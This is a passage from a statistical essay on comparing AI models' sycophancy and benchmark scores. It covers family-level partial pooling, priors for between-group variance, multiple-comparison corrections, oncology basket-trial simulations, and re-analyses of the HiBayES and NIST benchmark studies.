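Much of the evidence on real families concerns whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the average rate was 42 per cent. Sharing a company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, and sharing a company added only 2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

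In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open-weight models from five families and found an error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Correlations in per-question accuracy averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and by one measure the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. Some of that similarity arose because two of the entries were the same Molmo model with and without prompt engineering.

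These correlations make comparisons more precise, because subtracting two models' scores question by question removes more noise when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Given Bugaud's averages and models of similar accuracy, the standard error of a difference would be about 16 per cent smaller for models from the same family than for unrelated models.

But two models can fail on the same questions while one of them fails far more often. The family level relies on siblings having similar failure rates, and the evidence for that is more mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Company effects explained 14 to 34 per cent of the variation, depending on which models they included, and 32 to 47 per cent was specific to the individual model.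 Even after they allowed for company, release period and training compute, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Family information is still useful for prediction. *Sloth* (2024) proposed a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size and training data, in which families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill. One model per family is enough to estimate that efficiency. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave each family a random ability drawn from a common distribution, much like φ_f above. They fitted this to 285 models from 170 families, then used smaller models to predict the scores of larger, held-out models in the same family. Nearly all of their 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the actual score.

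However, their formula determines a model's ability entirely from its family, size and amount of training data. Two siblings with the same size and data get the same ability, so the formula has no equivalent of τ and can't account for one release being worse than the other. They also count a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Fine-tuning could easily change sycophancy, so a family grouping that works well for exam scores may be too broad for sycophancy.

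*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on five sycophancy scales. The models filled in blanks in short scenarios, and each choice scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. Among the five developers with complete results, Anthropic had the lowest average on every scale. Across the study's wider set of behaviours, the standard deviation between developers' averages was typically 0.84 to 2.09 times the standard deviation among a developer's own models. With about three models per developer, chance would produce a ratio of about 0.6, so the lower end of this range is weak evidence for a family effect and the upper end is strong evidence.

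The same data contain a real example of the reversal described above. On deference to authority, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.69 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.73, so the Llama model was very slightly less sycophantic. Meta's models averaged 1.94 and Anthropic's 1.59. Shrinking each model's score towards its developer's average would put Claude ahead unless the model's own score got at least 90 per cent of the weight. Much of Meta's high average comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 2.25, and it would be odd to mark down the 70B model because a model with about a ninth of its parameters did badly.

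Bosnjakovic compared major new versions with their predecessors on sycophancy and related faults, and the newer model scored lower (better) in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller updates did not show this pattern. The estimate for a major new version should therefore shrink towards a figure somewhat below its family's past average. An analyst can do this by adding version and size as predictors, since fitting a family level does not automatically account for them.

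Some evidence also counts against grouping models by family. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated psychology experiments on two models from each of five families, and only the two Mistral models consistently behaved alike.

Some evaluations include family as a level in the statistical model. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages. They gave each family its own baseline and its own effect of size, and they warn that without such terms the intervals would be too narrow. They found no reliable evidence that the gap shrinks as models get larger. Some families appear in only one size, so their estimated effect of size comes from the other families.

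By contrast, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy in medical conversations, partially pools five models without grouping them into families. It uses partial pooling because ignoring the grouping of answers by question and model would produce too many false positives.

### Estimating spread from a handful of families

A comparison of major developers might include three to six families, which is very few for estimating κ. Suppose an analyst knew every family's mean exactly, and those means had a standard deviation of 10 points. A 95 per cent interval for κ would run from about 5 to 63 points with three families, 6 to 25 with six, and 9 to 12 with 100.

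The value of κ can decide the comparison between A and B. With six models per family, the pooled gap is close to 7.1 points if κ is very large, 3.9 if κ is 2, and only 0.7 if κ is zero. The estimate can be exactly zero, because maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method, sometimes returns zero for the between-group variance when there are very few groups (*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, 2025).

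A Bayesian fit avoids the zero estimate by adding a prior for κ, but with only three families the prior strongly influences the result. Common priors differ mainly in how they treat very small and very large values. According to *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models*, Gelman suggested in 2006 using a flat prior on the standard deviation when there are at least five groups. With fewer than three, he explained, a flat prior does not produce a valid probability distribution. With about three, it can give implausibly large estimates, so he recommended a half-t or half-Cauchy prior instead. Both are roughly flat near zero and decline slowly at larger values.

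*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2011) also recommends the half-Cauchy as a default. It argues against the older inverse-gamma prior, whose density falls to zero at zero and so rules out in advance that the groups are all the same.

The half-Cauchy prior still gives some probability to very large standard deviations. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) prefers a half-normal prior, which has lighter tails, partly because its trials have at least 100 sites, enough for the data to determine the spread well. Six AI developers are too few for that, but large values can be ruled out because sycophancy rates lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Their standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 50 points, and anything above 20 would be surprising. An analyst can choose a prior that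 reflects this, but should still try more than one prior.

The within-family spread τ is somewhat easier to estimate because every family contributes to it. But with 18 models in six families, an estimate of 3 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 2.2 to 5.0, if we ignore noise in the scores. As τ increases across that interval, the estimate for the release that scored 35 rises from 23.4 to 29.1. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested memory and hallucination in six models, describes its estimates of the variation between models as "indicative rather than precise".

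The examples also use the same τ for every family. Bosnjakovic gives model-level results for the most and least uniform developers on four scales. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.05 to 0.22 for Anthropic's three models and 0.51 to 1.19 for Meta's. With one shared τ, the fit would shrink the estimates for Anthropic's models too little and those for Meta's too much. Each family could in principle have its own τ, but three models are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

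### Letting an outlier escape

The first example went wrong because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to models far from their family mean. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with few degrees of freedom, allows for an occasional model that is very different from the rest of its family. The further a score is from the family mean, the more likely the model is to be one of these exceptions, and the less its estimate shrinks toward that mean.

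Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 3, the estimate for the release that scored 35 rises from 25.4 to 28.3. This hides less of the regression, though the estimate is still well below 35. Ordinary models are subject to more shrinkage, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation is also more concentrated near its center. Model A's estimate becomes 20.9 instead of 21.4 and model B's becomes 29.1 instead of 28.6, so the already exaggerated gap between them grows slightly, from 7.1 points to 8.1.

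### Whether to pool a named pair

Some recent studies do not pool the models they name. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), on sycophancy in models that process both images and text, estimates each model's mean separately and partially pools only the test items. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also estimates its models' means separately, but pools the questions and participants, then applies a Holm correction to the comparisons between models.

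This suits a claim like "A is less sycophantic than B", which most readers would take as a report of how those two models behaved in testing. In the second example, B's developer could fairly complain that B lost mainly because of the company's other models.

Someone who has to choose between A and B with only 100 prompts for each will usually choose better by taking the families into account. If the family means are known and the assumptions hold, the probability that A is really the less sycophantic model is 98 per cent, compared with 64 per cent from the two scores alone. Bosnjakovic calls a developer's record "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement", which seems right. A published comparison should include the separate estimates, and if it also includes pooled ones, it should show how much of the gap between A and B comes from data on other models in their families.

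### When to act on a suspected regression

An evaluator who suspects a regression must eventually do something about it, such as holding back the release, or let it go. Let p be the probability that the regression is real, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

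If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the probability of a regression is above 10 per cent. The usual significance test is much stricter. With no pooling and no prior information, an increase is significant at the 5 per cent level only when the probability that it is real reaches 97.5 per cent. Waiting for that threshold before acting makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss.

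For the release that scored 35, suppose that a regression means a true rate above 30 per cent:

| Fit | Estimated rate | Probability of a regression | Act above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 35.0% | 89% | Yes |
| Family, normal distribution | 25.4% | 3% | No |
| Family, heavy-tailed distribution | 28.3% | 36% | Yes |

All three rows use the same 100 prompts. If the evaluator ran a new test with 1,600 prompts and the release scored 35 again, even the normal version would give a probability of regression above 99 per cent.

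## Simulations in which the true differences are known

An AI model's true sycophancy rate is unknown, so researchers can't check directly how often a method of comparing models gives the wrong answer. In a simulation, they choose the true values themselves, generate noisy data from them, run each analysis and count the errors. The main simulations of partial pooling come from education, ecology and cancer research, where schools, species and tumour types play the same role as tasks or models in an AI evaluation.

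Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether analysts who use partial pooling need to correct for multiple comparisons. One concluded that they usually don't, while the other, which was much larger, concluded that they often do.

### Eight schools, a thousand times

Gelman and colleagues based their simulation on the SAT coaching study. They kept the real standard errors of the eight schools and drew eight true coaching effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. They then generated a noisy estimate for each school and compared all 28 pairs of schools, counting a difference as significant if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors. They ran this 1,000 times, then repeated it with a standard deviation of 10. They used flat priors, so partial pooling had no outside information.

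The last two columns of this table follow from the published percentages:

| True spread | Fit | Significant | Right direction, if significant | Correct claims per 1,000 comparisons | Sign errors per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate | 7% | 63% | 44 | 26 |
| 5 points | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% | 4 | under 1 |
| 10 points | Separate | 12% | 86% | 103 | 17 |
| 10 points | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% | 29 | 1 |

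With the narrower spread, at least one difference was significant in 47 per cent of runs with separate fitting and 5 per cent with partial pooling.

Partial pooling also removed most of the correct claims. No two simulated schools have exactly the same effect, so every nonsignificant comparison is a false negative. For every 1,000 comparisons with a spread of 10, partial pooling avoided about 16 sign errors but lost about 74 correct claims. Early in their article, Gelman and colleagues write that partial pooling does not reduce the power to detect true differences the way many traditional corrections do. After the simulation, they accept that more reliable comparisons require researchers "to claim confidence in fewer of them".

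The simulations did not include a traditional correction, but its effect is easy to calculate from the same standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 28 tests would leave about 0.4 per cent of comparisons significant with a spread of 5, and about 1.7 per cent with a spread of 10. So partial pooling is about as strict as Bonferroni when the schools are nearly alike, but supports almost twice as many claims as Bonferroni when they differ more.

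The same calculation suggests that, for separate fitting, the published percentages of significant differences with the right sign are too low. They should be about 80 per cent instead of 63 with a spread of 5, and about 94 per cent instead of 86 with a spread of 10. Separate fitting would still make many more sign errors than partial pooling, but the gap would be smaller than the table shows.

### States that really do differ

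Gelman and colleagues also looked at a case with large differences, the average maths scores of fourth-graders in each US state in 2007. The official comparisons use a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, whereas a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of reporting any false positive. Partial pooling supported more claims of differences between states than the false-discovery correction did.

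They explain that the correction guards against the possibility that the states are all the same, which the data have already ruled out. Partial pooling estimates a wide spread between states, so it shrinks the differences very little.

Part of the gain comes from a looser cutoff, though. Gelman and colleagues claimed a difference whenever at least 950 of 1,000 simulated draws put one state ahead of the other. Since either state could be higher, this corresponds to testing at the 10 per cent level, and a 5 per cent test would require 975 draws. The data are also real, so nobody can say how many of the extra claims were correct.

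### Pairs that are exactly equal

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested partial pooling on simulated data resembling the messier data that ecologists collect. They simulated 2,016 scenarios with 100 datasets each. Each scenario had 5, 10 or 20 groups, with 3 to 1,000 observations in the largest groups. The standard deviation between groups was 0.1, 1 or 10 times that of the noise in a single observation. In seven out of eight scenarios, some groups had much less data than others.

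Ogle and colleagues also made some of the groups exactly equal. The true difference was zero for 2 of the 10 pairs with five groups, 4 of the 45 pairs with ten groups, and 8 of the 190 pairs with twenty groups. A significant result for one of these pairs is a false positive in the strict sense, which could not occur in the eight-schools simulation.

To measure how strongly each fit pooled its groups, they defined a partial pooling index:

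index = (p_separate − p_partial) / (p_separate − p_complete)

Here p is the effective number of parameters, which is roughly the number of quantities a fit estimates freely from the data. For six tasks, p is about six with separate fitting, because each task has its own mean, and one with complete pooling. If p is three with partial pooling, the index is (6 − 3)/(6 − 1), or 0.6. An index of 0 means no pooling and 1 means complete pooling. When all groups have the same amount of data, the index is roughly 1 − w, where w is the weight from the shrinkage formula. The six sycophancy tasks in the earlier example had a w of 0.59, so their index would be about 0.4.

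As expected, a higher index was associated with fewer false positives and more false negatives. Yet the chance of at least one false positive exceeded 5 per cent in about 73 per cent of the scenarios. Even for single comparisons, the false positive rate exceeded 5 per cent in about 60 per cent of the scenarios.

The hierarchical model's chance of at least one false positive was still never higher than with separate fitting, and was often much lower. But it had slightly less power to detect any given real difference. The chance of missing at least one real difference was almost the same for both.

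Ogle and colleagues estimated how high the pooling index must be for the chance of at least one false positive to fall to 5 per cent. This threshold was between 0.50 and 0.64 when the groups had equal amounts of data and between 0.57 and 0.65 when they did not, and it rose with the number of groups. An analyst whose index is above 0.65 therefore probably needs no further correction, at least with up to 20 groups. However, on a real dataset of 49 plant species, with 4,704 possible comparisons, the chance of a false positive was high for its index. Calculating the index also requires a separate fit, which failed to converge on two other real datasets.

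The figures of 73 and 60 per cent are rough because each scenario's error rate is estimated from only 100 datasets. If a scenario's true chance of at least one false positive were exactly 5 per cent, the estimate would still exceed 5 per cent about 38 per cent of the time.

In an earlier version of the study, *When and how should we adjust for multiple comparisons*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2016) reported on 256 scenarios and concluded that analysts with equal group sizes needed no correction, however many comparisons they made. They withdrew that general conclusion in the 2019 study, because even equal groups need an index of at least 0.5 to go without correction.

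### Why uneven groups cause trouble

Partial pooling shrinks the estimates for smaller groups more, so two groups with the same true value can get different estimates if one has more data than the other.

Suppose the average model is sycophantic 10 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. Two models both have a true rate of 20 per cent. One has answered 1,600 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1 point, and the other has answered 25, which gives a standard error of 8. On average, partial pooling will estimate 19.6 per cent for the first model and 12.8 per cent for the second. The second estimate has a large reported uncertainty, but an analyst would still wrongly conclude that the models differ about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if each model were fitted separately.

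These false positives occur because both models are far from the average. If their true rates were 10 per cent instead, both estimates would shrink towards the correct value and false positives would almost disappear. The risk of a false positive is therefore greatest for unusual models with little data, such as a new model that has been tested on only a few of the tasks on a leaderboard.

### Why the two studies disagree

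Much of the disagreement comes from the scenarios each team chose. In the eight-schools simulation, the standard errors are large compared with the true differences, so pooling is strong. The pooling index, 1 − w, is about 0.85 when the true differences have a spread of 5 and about 0.6 when they have a spread of 10. At 0.85, partial pooling found any significant difference in only 5 per cent of runs, which fits the threshold that Ogle and colleagues found.

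Two thirds of the ecologists' scenarios are very different, because the groups in them differ from one another at least as much as single observations do. Even with only three observations per group, the index would be about 0.25, and with more data it would be lower still. Partial pooling does very little in such cases, so its results should resemble those of separate fitting. If two, four or eight equal pairs are tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10, 19 or 34 per cent. The figure of 73 per cent therefore reflects the mix of scenarios more than how often partial pooling fails in practice.

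In both simulations, strong pooling controls false positives and weak pooling does not. Neither shows whether an analyst with weakly pooled groups should worry about false positives.

Gelman and colleagues would say no, because weakly pooled groups plainly differ and because their concern is sign errors, not strict false positives. Counting only sign errors reduces the problem. If the equal pairs instead differed very slightly, a test would still find a significant difference about 5 per cent of the time, but half of those findings would have the right sign. With eight such pairs, the chance of at least one sign error would be about 18 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for at least one false positive.

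But 18 per cent is still high, and the findings with the right sign would greatly exaggerate a tiny difference. Either error would embarrass an analyst who publishes a ranking.

How much partial pooling shrinks differences also depends on the spread across all the groups. If 18 of 20 models on a leaderboard differ widely and the other two are nearly identical, partial pooling will hardly shrink the estimated difference between those two. Nearly identical models are common. A developer may release two versions a few weeks apart, or two companies may serve the same open-weight model, in which case it is quite plausible that their true scores are exactly equal.

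Gelman and colleagues advise against classical corrections in social science and programme evaluation, but they accept some exceptions. One is a study claiming that very attractive parents have more daughters, which rested on one of about 20 possible comparisons. True differences in sex ratio are usually below 1 percentage point, so they write that classical corrections "may not be such a bad idea" there. They add that a properly designed study would not need them. They also say that false-discovery corrections may make particular sense in genetics, where a vast number of effects may be exactly zero.

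When comparing very similar models from one developer, an analyst can add the family level described in the previous section. This makes comparisons within the family more cautious, even if the rest of the leaderboard is very diverse. An analyst who doesn't use a family level, and whose index is well below 0.65, should correct for multiple comparisons before identifying significant pairs.

### When a drug fails in one tumour type

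Both simulations compare groups with each other, but many practical claims compare a group with a fixed standard. Cancer researchers have found that partial pooling can produce far more false positives than separate fitting in comparisons with a fixed standard.

A basket trial tests one drug in several types of cancer that share a genetic mutation. Each type may have only a few patients, so researchers would like to borrow information across types. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated a trial with four tumour types and up to 30 patients in each. The drug is of no use in a type if only 20 per cent of patients respond to it, and promising if 35 per cent do. They set the cutoffs so that a drug that fails everywhere has a 10 per cent chance of a false positive in each type, whichever method the analyst uses. They then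 ran 5,000 trials for each of 33 scenarios, including these:

| True situation | Result | Separate | Hierarchical | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in all four types (35% respond) | Detects the effect in a given type | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| Works in three types (45% respond), fails in one | False positive in the failing type | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Works in one type (35% respond), fails in three | Detects the effect in that type | 72% | 57% | 69% |
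| Works in one type (35% respond), fails in three | False positive in a given failing type | 10% | 26% | 13% |

Partial pooling helps a lot when the drug works in every type. When the drug fails in one type, partial pooling raises the chance of approving it there from 10 to 55 per cent. When the drug works in only one type, partial pooling increases both false positives and false negatives.

As with the earlier comparisons against zero, the z-score formula does not prevent errors here. Shrinkage pulls the estimate for the failing type up towards the successful ones and above the 20 per cent threshold. The same thing could happen if a developer released a model only if it was sycophantic less than 10 per cent of the time on every task. If the model did well on three tasks and badly on one, partial pooling would make its result on the fourth look better than it is.

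This happens because four tumour types are too few to estimate the between-group variance. With enough types, the fit should estimate a large variance when they respond differently, and so pool less strongly. Chu and Yuan found almost the same distribution for the variance when the drug worked in all four types as when it worked in only two. Recruiting many more patients would not add types from which to estimate it. They used an inverse-gamma prior, as an earlier design had, and switching to a half-normal prior reduced the 55 per cent only to 49.

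Freidlin and Korn had reached a similar conclusion in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (2013). In their simulations, the outcomes contained too little information to show whether borrowing was appropriate. They suggested simple pooling if researchers have strong reasons beforehand to expect the drug to work about equally well in every tumour type. This is often a strong assumption. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites the MyPathway study, in which response to a two-drug combination differed greatly between tumour types with the same genetic change.

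### Ways to borrow more carefully

The "calibrated" column in the table is Chu and Yuan's own solution. They don't estimate the between-group variance in the usual way. They calculate it from T, a chi-squared statistic that grows as the response rates move apart:

τ² = exp(a + b log T)

Before the trial, they choose a and b by simulation, so that τ² is small when the drug works in every type and very large when it works in only some. This lowers the false positive rate from 55 per cent to 12 per cent while keeping part of the gain in power. The method works less well when the differences are moderate. If 30 per cent of patients respond in three types and 20 per cent in the fourth, the false positive rate in the fourth is 20 per cent, compared with 52 per cent under the ordinary hierarchical model. The method also pools either all the types or none, so a single clear failure prevents pooling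 among the successful types.

Exchangeable-nonexchangeable models let individual groups opt out. Each tumour type k has a probability π_k of belonging to a common population and a probability 1 − π_k of standing alone:

with probability π_k: θ_k ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − π_k: θ_k has its own separate prior

This resembles the heavy-tailed distribution in the previous section, since both can let an outlier avoid shrinkage. Researchers rarely know π_k, so they usually set it to 0.5 for every type. The data then update this probability, but Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) argue in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that the update is too small, so a failing type still borrows too much from the others.

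Their modified version first removes any type whose response rate differs from that of every other type by more than a chosen cutoff. For each remaining type, it sets π_k according to how much that type's results overlap with those of the others. In their simulations, the modified version kept false positives at the intended level in some scenarios with one unusual type, and had more power than separate fitting. In other scenarios it did no better than the standard version. A higher cutoff gives more power but also more false positives. The method uses the same responses both to decide how much to borrow and to estimate the effect.

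Daniells and colleagues also simulated baskets of unequal size, which most earlier work had neglected. The trial that motivated their work was meant to have 13 patients per basket but had only seven in the thyroid cancer basket. Daniells and colleagues adapted Chu and Yuan's calibration, which assumed baskets of equal size. When sizes differ, it matters which baskets fail, so the calibration has to cover every combination of successes and failures.

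More recent work has not found a method that is best in every case. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) extends the exchangeable-nonexchangeable approach to trials that measure both benefit and toxicity. One version kept false positives low and stable in every scenario where the drug had no effect, but the paper recommends a different version when researchers expect effects across types to be either similar or very different.

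In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. The guidance covers borrowing information across populations within a trial, according to the FDA's one-page summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). On the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, a speaker says that the usual criterion of limiting the chance of at least one false positive may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information. Success would then usually depend on the probability that the drug's effect exceeds a threshold.

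Companies still have to consider error rates. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists safeguards for borrowing and an advance evaluation of how the design will perform among the draft's main expectations. AI evaluators could easily check their own designs before testing a model. They could simulate a suite in which the model does badly on exactly one task and count how often their analysis misses the problem.

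### Two models and three unequal tasks

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends hierarchical models for suites whose tasks differ greatly in size, and supports this with a small simulation of two AI models on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A's true accuracy is 50 per cent on all three tasks. Model B's is 52.5 per cent on the smallest task and 50 per cent on the others, so its true lead, averaged over the tasks, is about 0.8 percentage points.

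*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* then supposes that A answers exactly half the questions correctly on every task, while B gets 115 of 200 right on the smallest task and exactly half on the others. A bootstrap, which draws new sets of questions at random from the originals to see how much the result varies, gives a 95 per cent interval of −1.0 to +5.9 points for B's average lead. The interval includes zero, so the analyst misses the difference.

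The alternative is a beta-binomial hierarchical model:

Y_ij ~ Binomial(N_j, θ_ij)

θ_ij ~ Beta(α_i, β_i)

Model i correctly answers Y_ij of the N_j questions in task j, and its true accuracy on that task is θ_ij. A beta distribution with parameters α_i and β_i describes how the model's accuracy varies between tasks. The parameters act like extra correct and incorrect answers added to the data. With this statistical model, the interval for B's lead is 0.3 to 2.1 points, which correctly excludes zero.

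However, the priors largely determine this result. On each task, they have the same effect as adding about 2,000 correct and 2,000 incorrect answers for A, and about 2,100 correct and 1,900 incorrect for B. The analysis therefore starts by assuming an accuracy of about 50 per cent for A and 52.5 per cent for B. On the smallest task, each model has 200 real answers and about 4,000 added ones.

Suppose A and B had both answered exactly half the questions correctly on every task, across all 30,200 questions. With the same priors, B's estimated lead would still be about 1.1 points, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.0, and the analyst would conclude that B was better.

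Neutral priors, which give both models 2,000 extra answers of each kind, shrink B's lead in the original data from 2.5 points to about 0.1, with an interval from about −0.8 to +1.0. Pooling weakens the evidence, as in the eight-schools simulation, and the analyst again misses the real difference.

The example is also a single invented dataset, so it can't show how often either method gets the answer right. A direct calculation shows that separate fitting would detect B's true lead in only about 8 per cent of repeated tests. The models differ only on the smallest task, where 200 questions are too few to detect a gap of 2.5 points. Detecting that gap four times out of five would take about 6,300 questions on that task, if the two models' errors are independent.

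## Re-analyses of AI benchmark results

In the simulations, how well partial pooling worked depended largely on the group differences that researchers had chosen in advance. With real AI models, analysts have to estimate those differences from benchmark results. Re-analyses of those results show how much partial pooling shifts the estimates in practice and whether it changes anyone's conclusions, but not how many errors it produces, because the true ranking is unknown.

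### From classifiers to language models

Machine-learning researchers had the same problem with classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories such as spam and legitimate email. They had to decide which of two classifiers was better after running both on a few dozen datasets. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended treating each dataset as one observation. For two classifiers, he favoured the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the gap in accuracy, then compares the total of the ranks where one classifier did better with the total where the other did. For three or more, he favoured the Friedman test, which compares the classifiers' average ranks across the datasets, followed by a correction for multiple comparisons.

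These tests suit claims about datasets of a certain kind, because they estimate uncertainty from how much the gap varies between datasets. But they ignore how precise each gap is, so a noisy gap from a tiny dataset can count as much as a precise one from a huge dataset.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, switched to partial pooling. They assumed that the true gaps between two classifiers on different datasets come from a common Student's t distribution, so noisy gap estimates shrink more than precise ones. They also calculated the probabilities that classifier A is better by more than 1 percentage point, that classifier B is, and that the gap is smaller than that, instead of testing whether the gap is exactly zero. An analyst can then conclude that two classifiers are practically equivalent, which a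 non-significant test does not show.

### HiBayES and the conventional tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a similar approach for language models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Their statistical model works on the log-odds scale, where 50 per cent is zero and the values have no upper or lower limit:

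correct answers ~ Binomial(number of questions, p)

log-odds of p = benchmark effect

benchmark effect ~ Normal(domain effect, σ_benchmark²)

domain effect ~ Normal(model effect, σ_domain²)

model effect ~ Normal(overall mean, σ_model²)

GPT-4o's result on one coding benchmark therefore affects its estimated result on the other more than it affects its estimates for reasoning.

Conventional t-tests showed GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (t = 6.02), and on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading benchmark (t = 5.18). The hierarchical fit also put GPT-4o ahead on both. On DS-1000, its 95 per cent intervals were 34 to 40 per cent for Claude and 47 to 53 per cent for GPT-4o.

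The agreement is expected, because DS-1000 has 1,000 questions and BoolQ has 3,270, which is enough data to bring the shrinkage weight w close to 1. Even if the standard deviation of true scores across benchmarks were only 0.3 on the log-odds scale, w for DS-1000 would be about 0.95.

Luettgau and colleagues say that the hierarchical intervals are wider than the conventional error bars and so guard against overconfidence. However, they compare 95 per cent intervals with error bars of one standard error, which are always narrower. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for a score of 37 per cent on 1,000 questions also runs from 34 to 40 per cent.

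Luettgau and colleagues' hierarchical method makes more difference to a model's overall score. Claude answered 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Complete pooling gives 78 per cent, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average of the two percentages would give a similar result, but they doubt that its standard error would be reliable. With only two domains, a hierarchical model can't estimate the variation between domains well either.

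They especially recommend the method when there are fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation, but the prior then needs care. In the GPT-4o comparison, the prior for each standard deviation is half-normal with a scale of 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50 per cent. If a benchmark had only 20 questions and the between-benchmark standard deviation were 0.1, the weight w on the benchmark's own data would be only about 0.05. Differences can be much larger than 2.5 points (Claude's two domains differ by 37), so an analyst who reused this prior on a small suite could easily miss a real one.

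The statistical model also treats the benchmarks as nested within each language model, although both language models answered the same questions. It has no term for a benchmark that is easy for both. This omission barely affects the result for a single large benchmark, but it makes the comparison of overall ability less precise.

### Overlapping intervals

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two models by their 95 per cent intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, the models perform equivalently.

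Requiring two 95 per cent confidence intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary 5 per cent test. When two estimates are independent and equally precise, their intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors of a single estimate, whereas the ordinary test requires 2.77. The overlap rule therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6 per cent level, which means fewer false positives and more false negatives. It would have missed all 34 differences that Turkel and colleagues found by comparing models task by task, because the intervals overlapped for every pair.

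The rule for equivalence can fail badly when one model has little data. Suppose model A is sycophantic on 9 of 20 prompts and model B on 1,000 of 2,000. A's interval runs from roughly 26 to 66 per cent and B's from 48 to 52. Because B's interval lies inside A's, the rule calls the models equivalent, although A's true rate could be 20 points below B's. Corani and colleagues avoid this by estimating the probability that the gap between the two rates is small.

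Luettgau and colleagues also say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single fit estimates everything at once. But in Ogle and colleagues' simulations, partial pooling controlled false positives only when it was strong, with a pooling index of at least about 0.5 to 0.65. With a w of 0.95, the index is about 0.05, so shrinkage gives an analyst who compares many models on large benchmarks almost no protection against false positives.

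### Fixed questions and the wider set

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from a longer report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). In that report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

To see how far the two standard errors can differ, suppose a model answers each of n questions K times. Its results vary between questions, and also within them, because it doesn't always give the same answer. With those two variances written as "between" and "within", the standard errors are

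for these questions: √(within / (n·K))

for questions of this kind: √(between / n + within / (n·K))

Take an invented model that scores 70 per cent on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Suppose two thirds of that is between questions:

| Claim | Runs per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 198 questions | 1 | 1.9 points |
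| These 198 questions | 10 | 0.6 points |
| Questions of this kind | 1 | 3.3 points |
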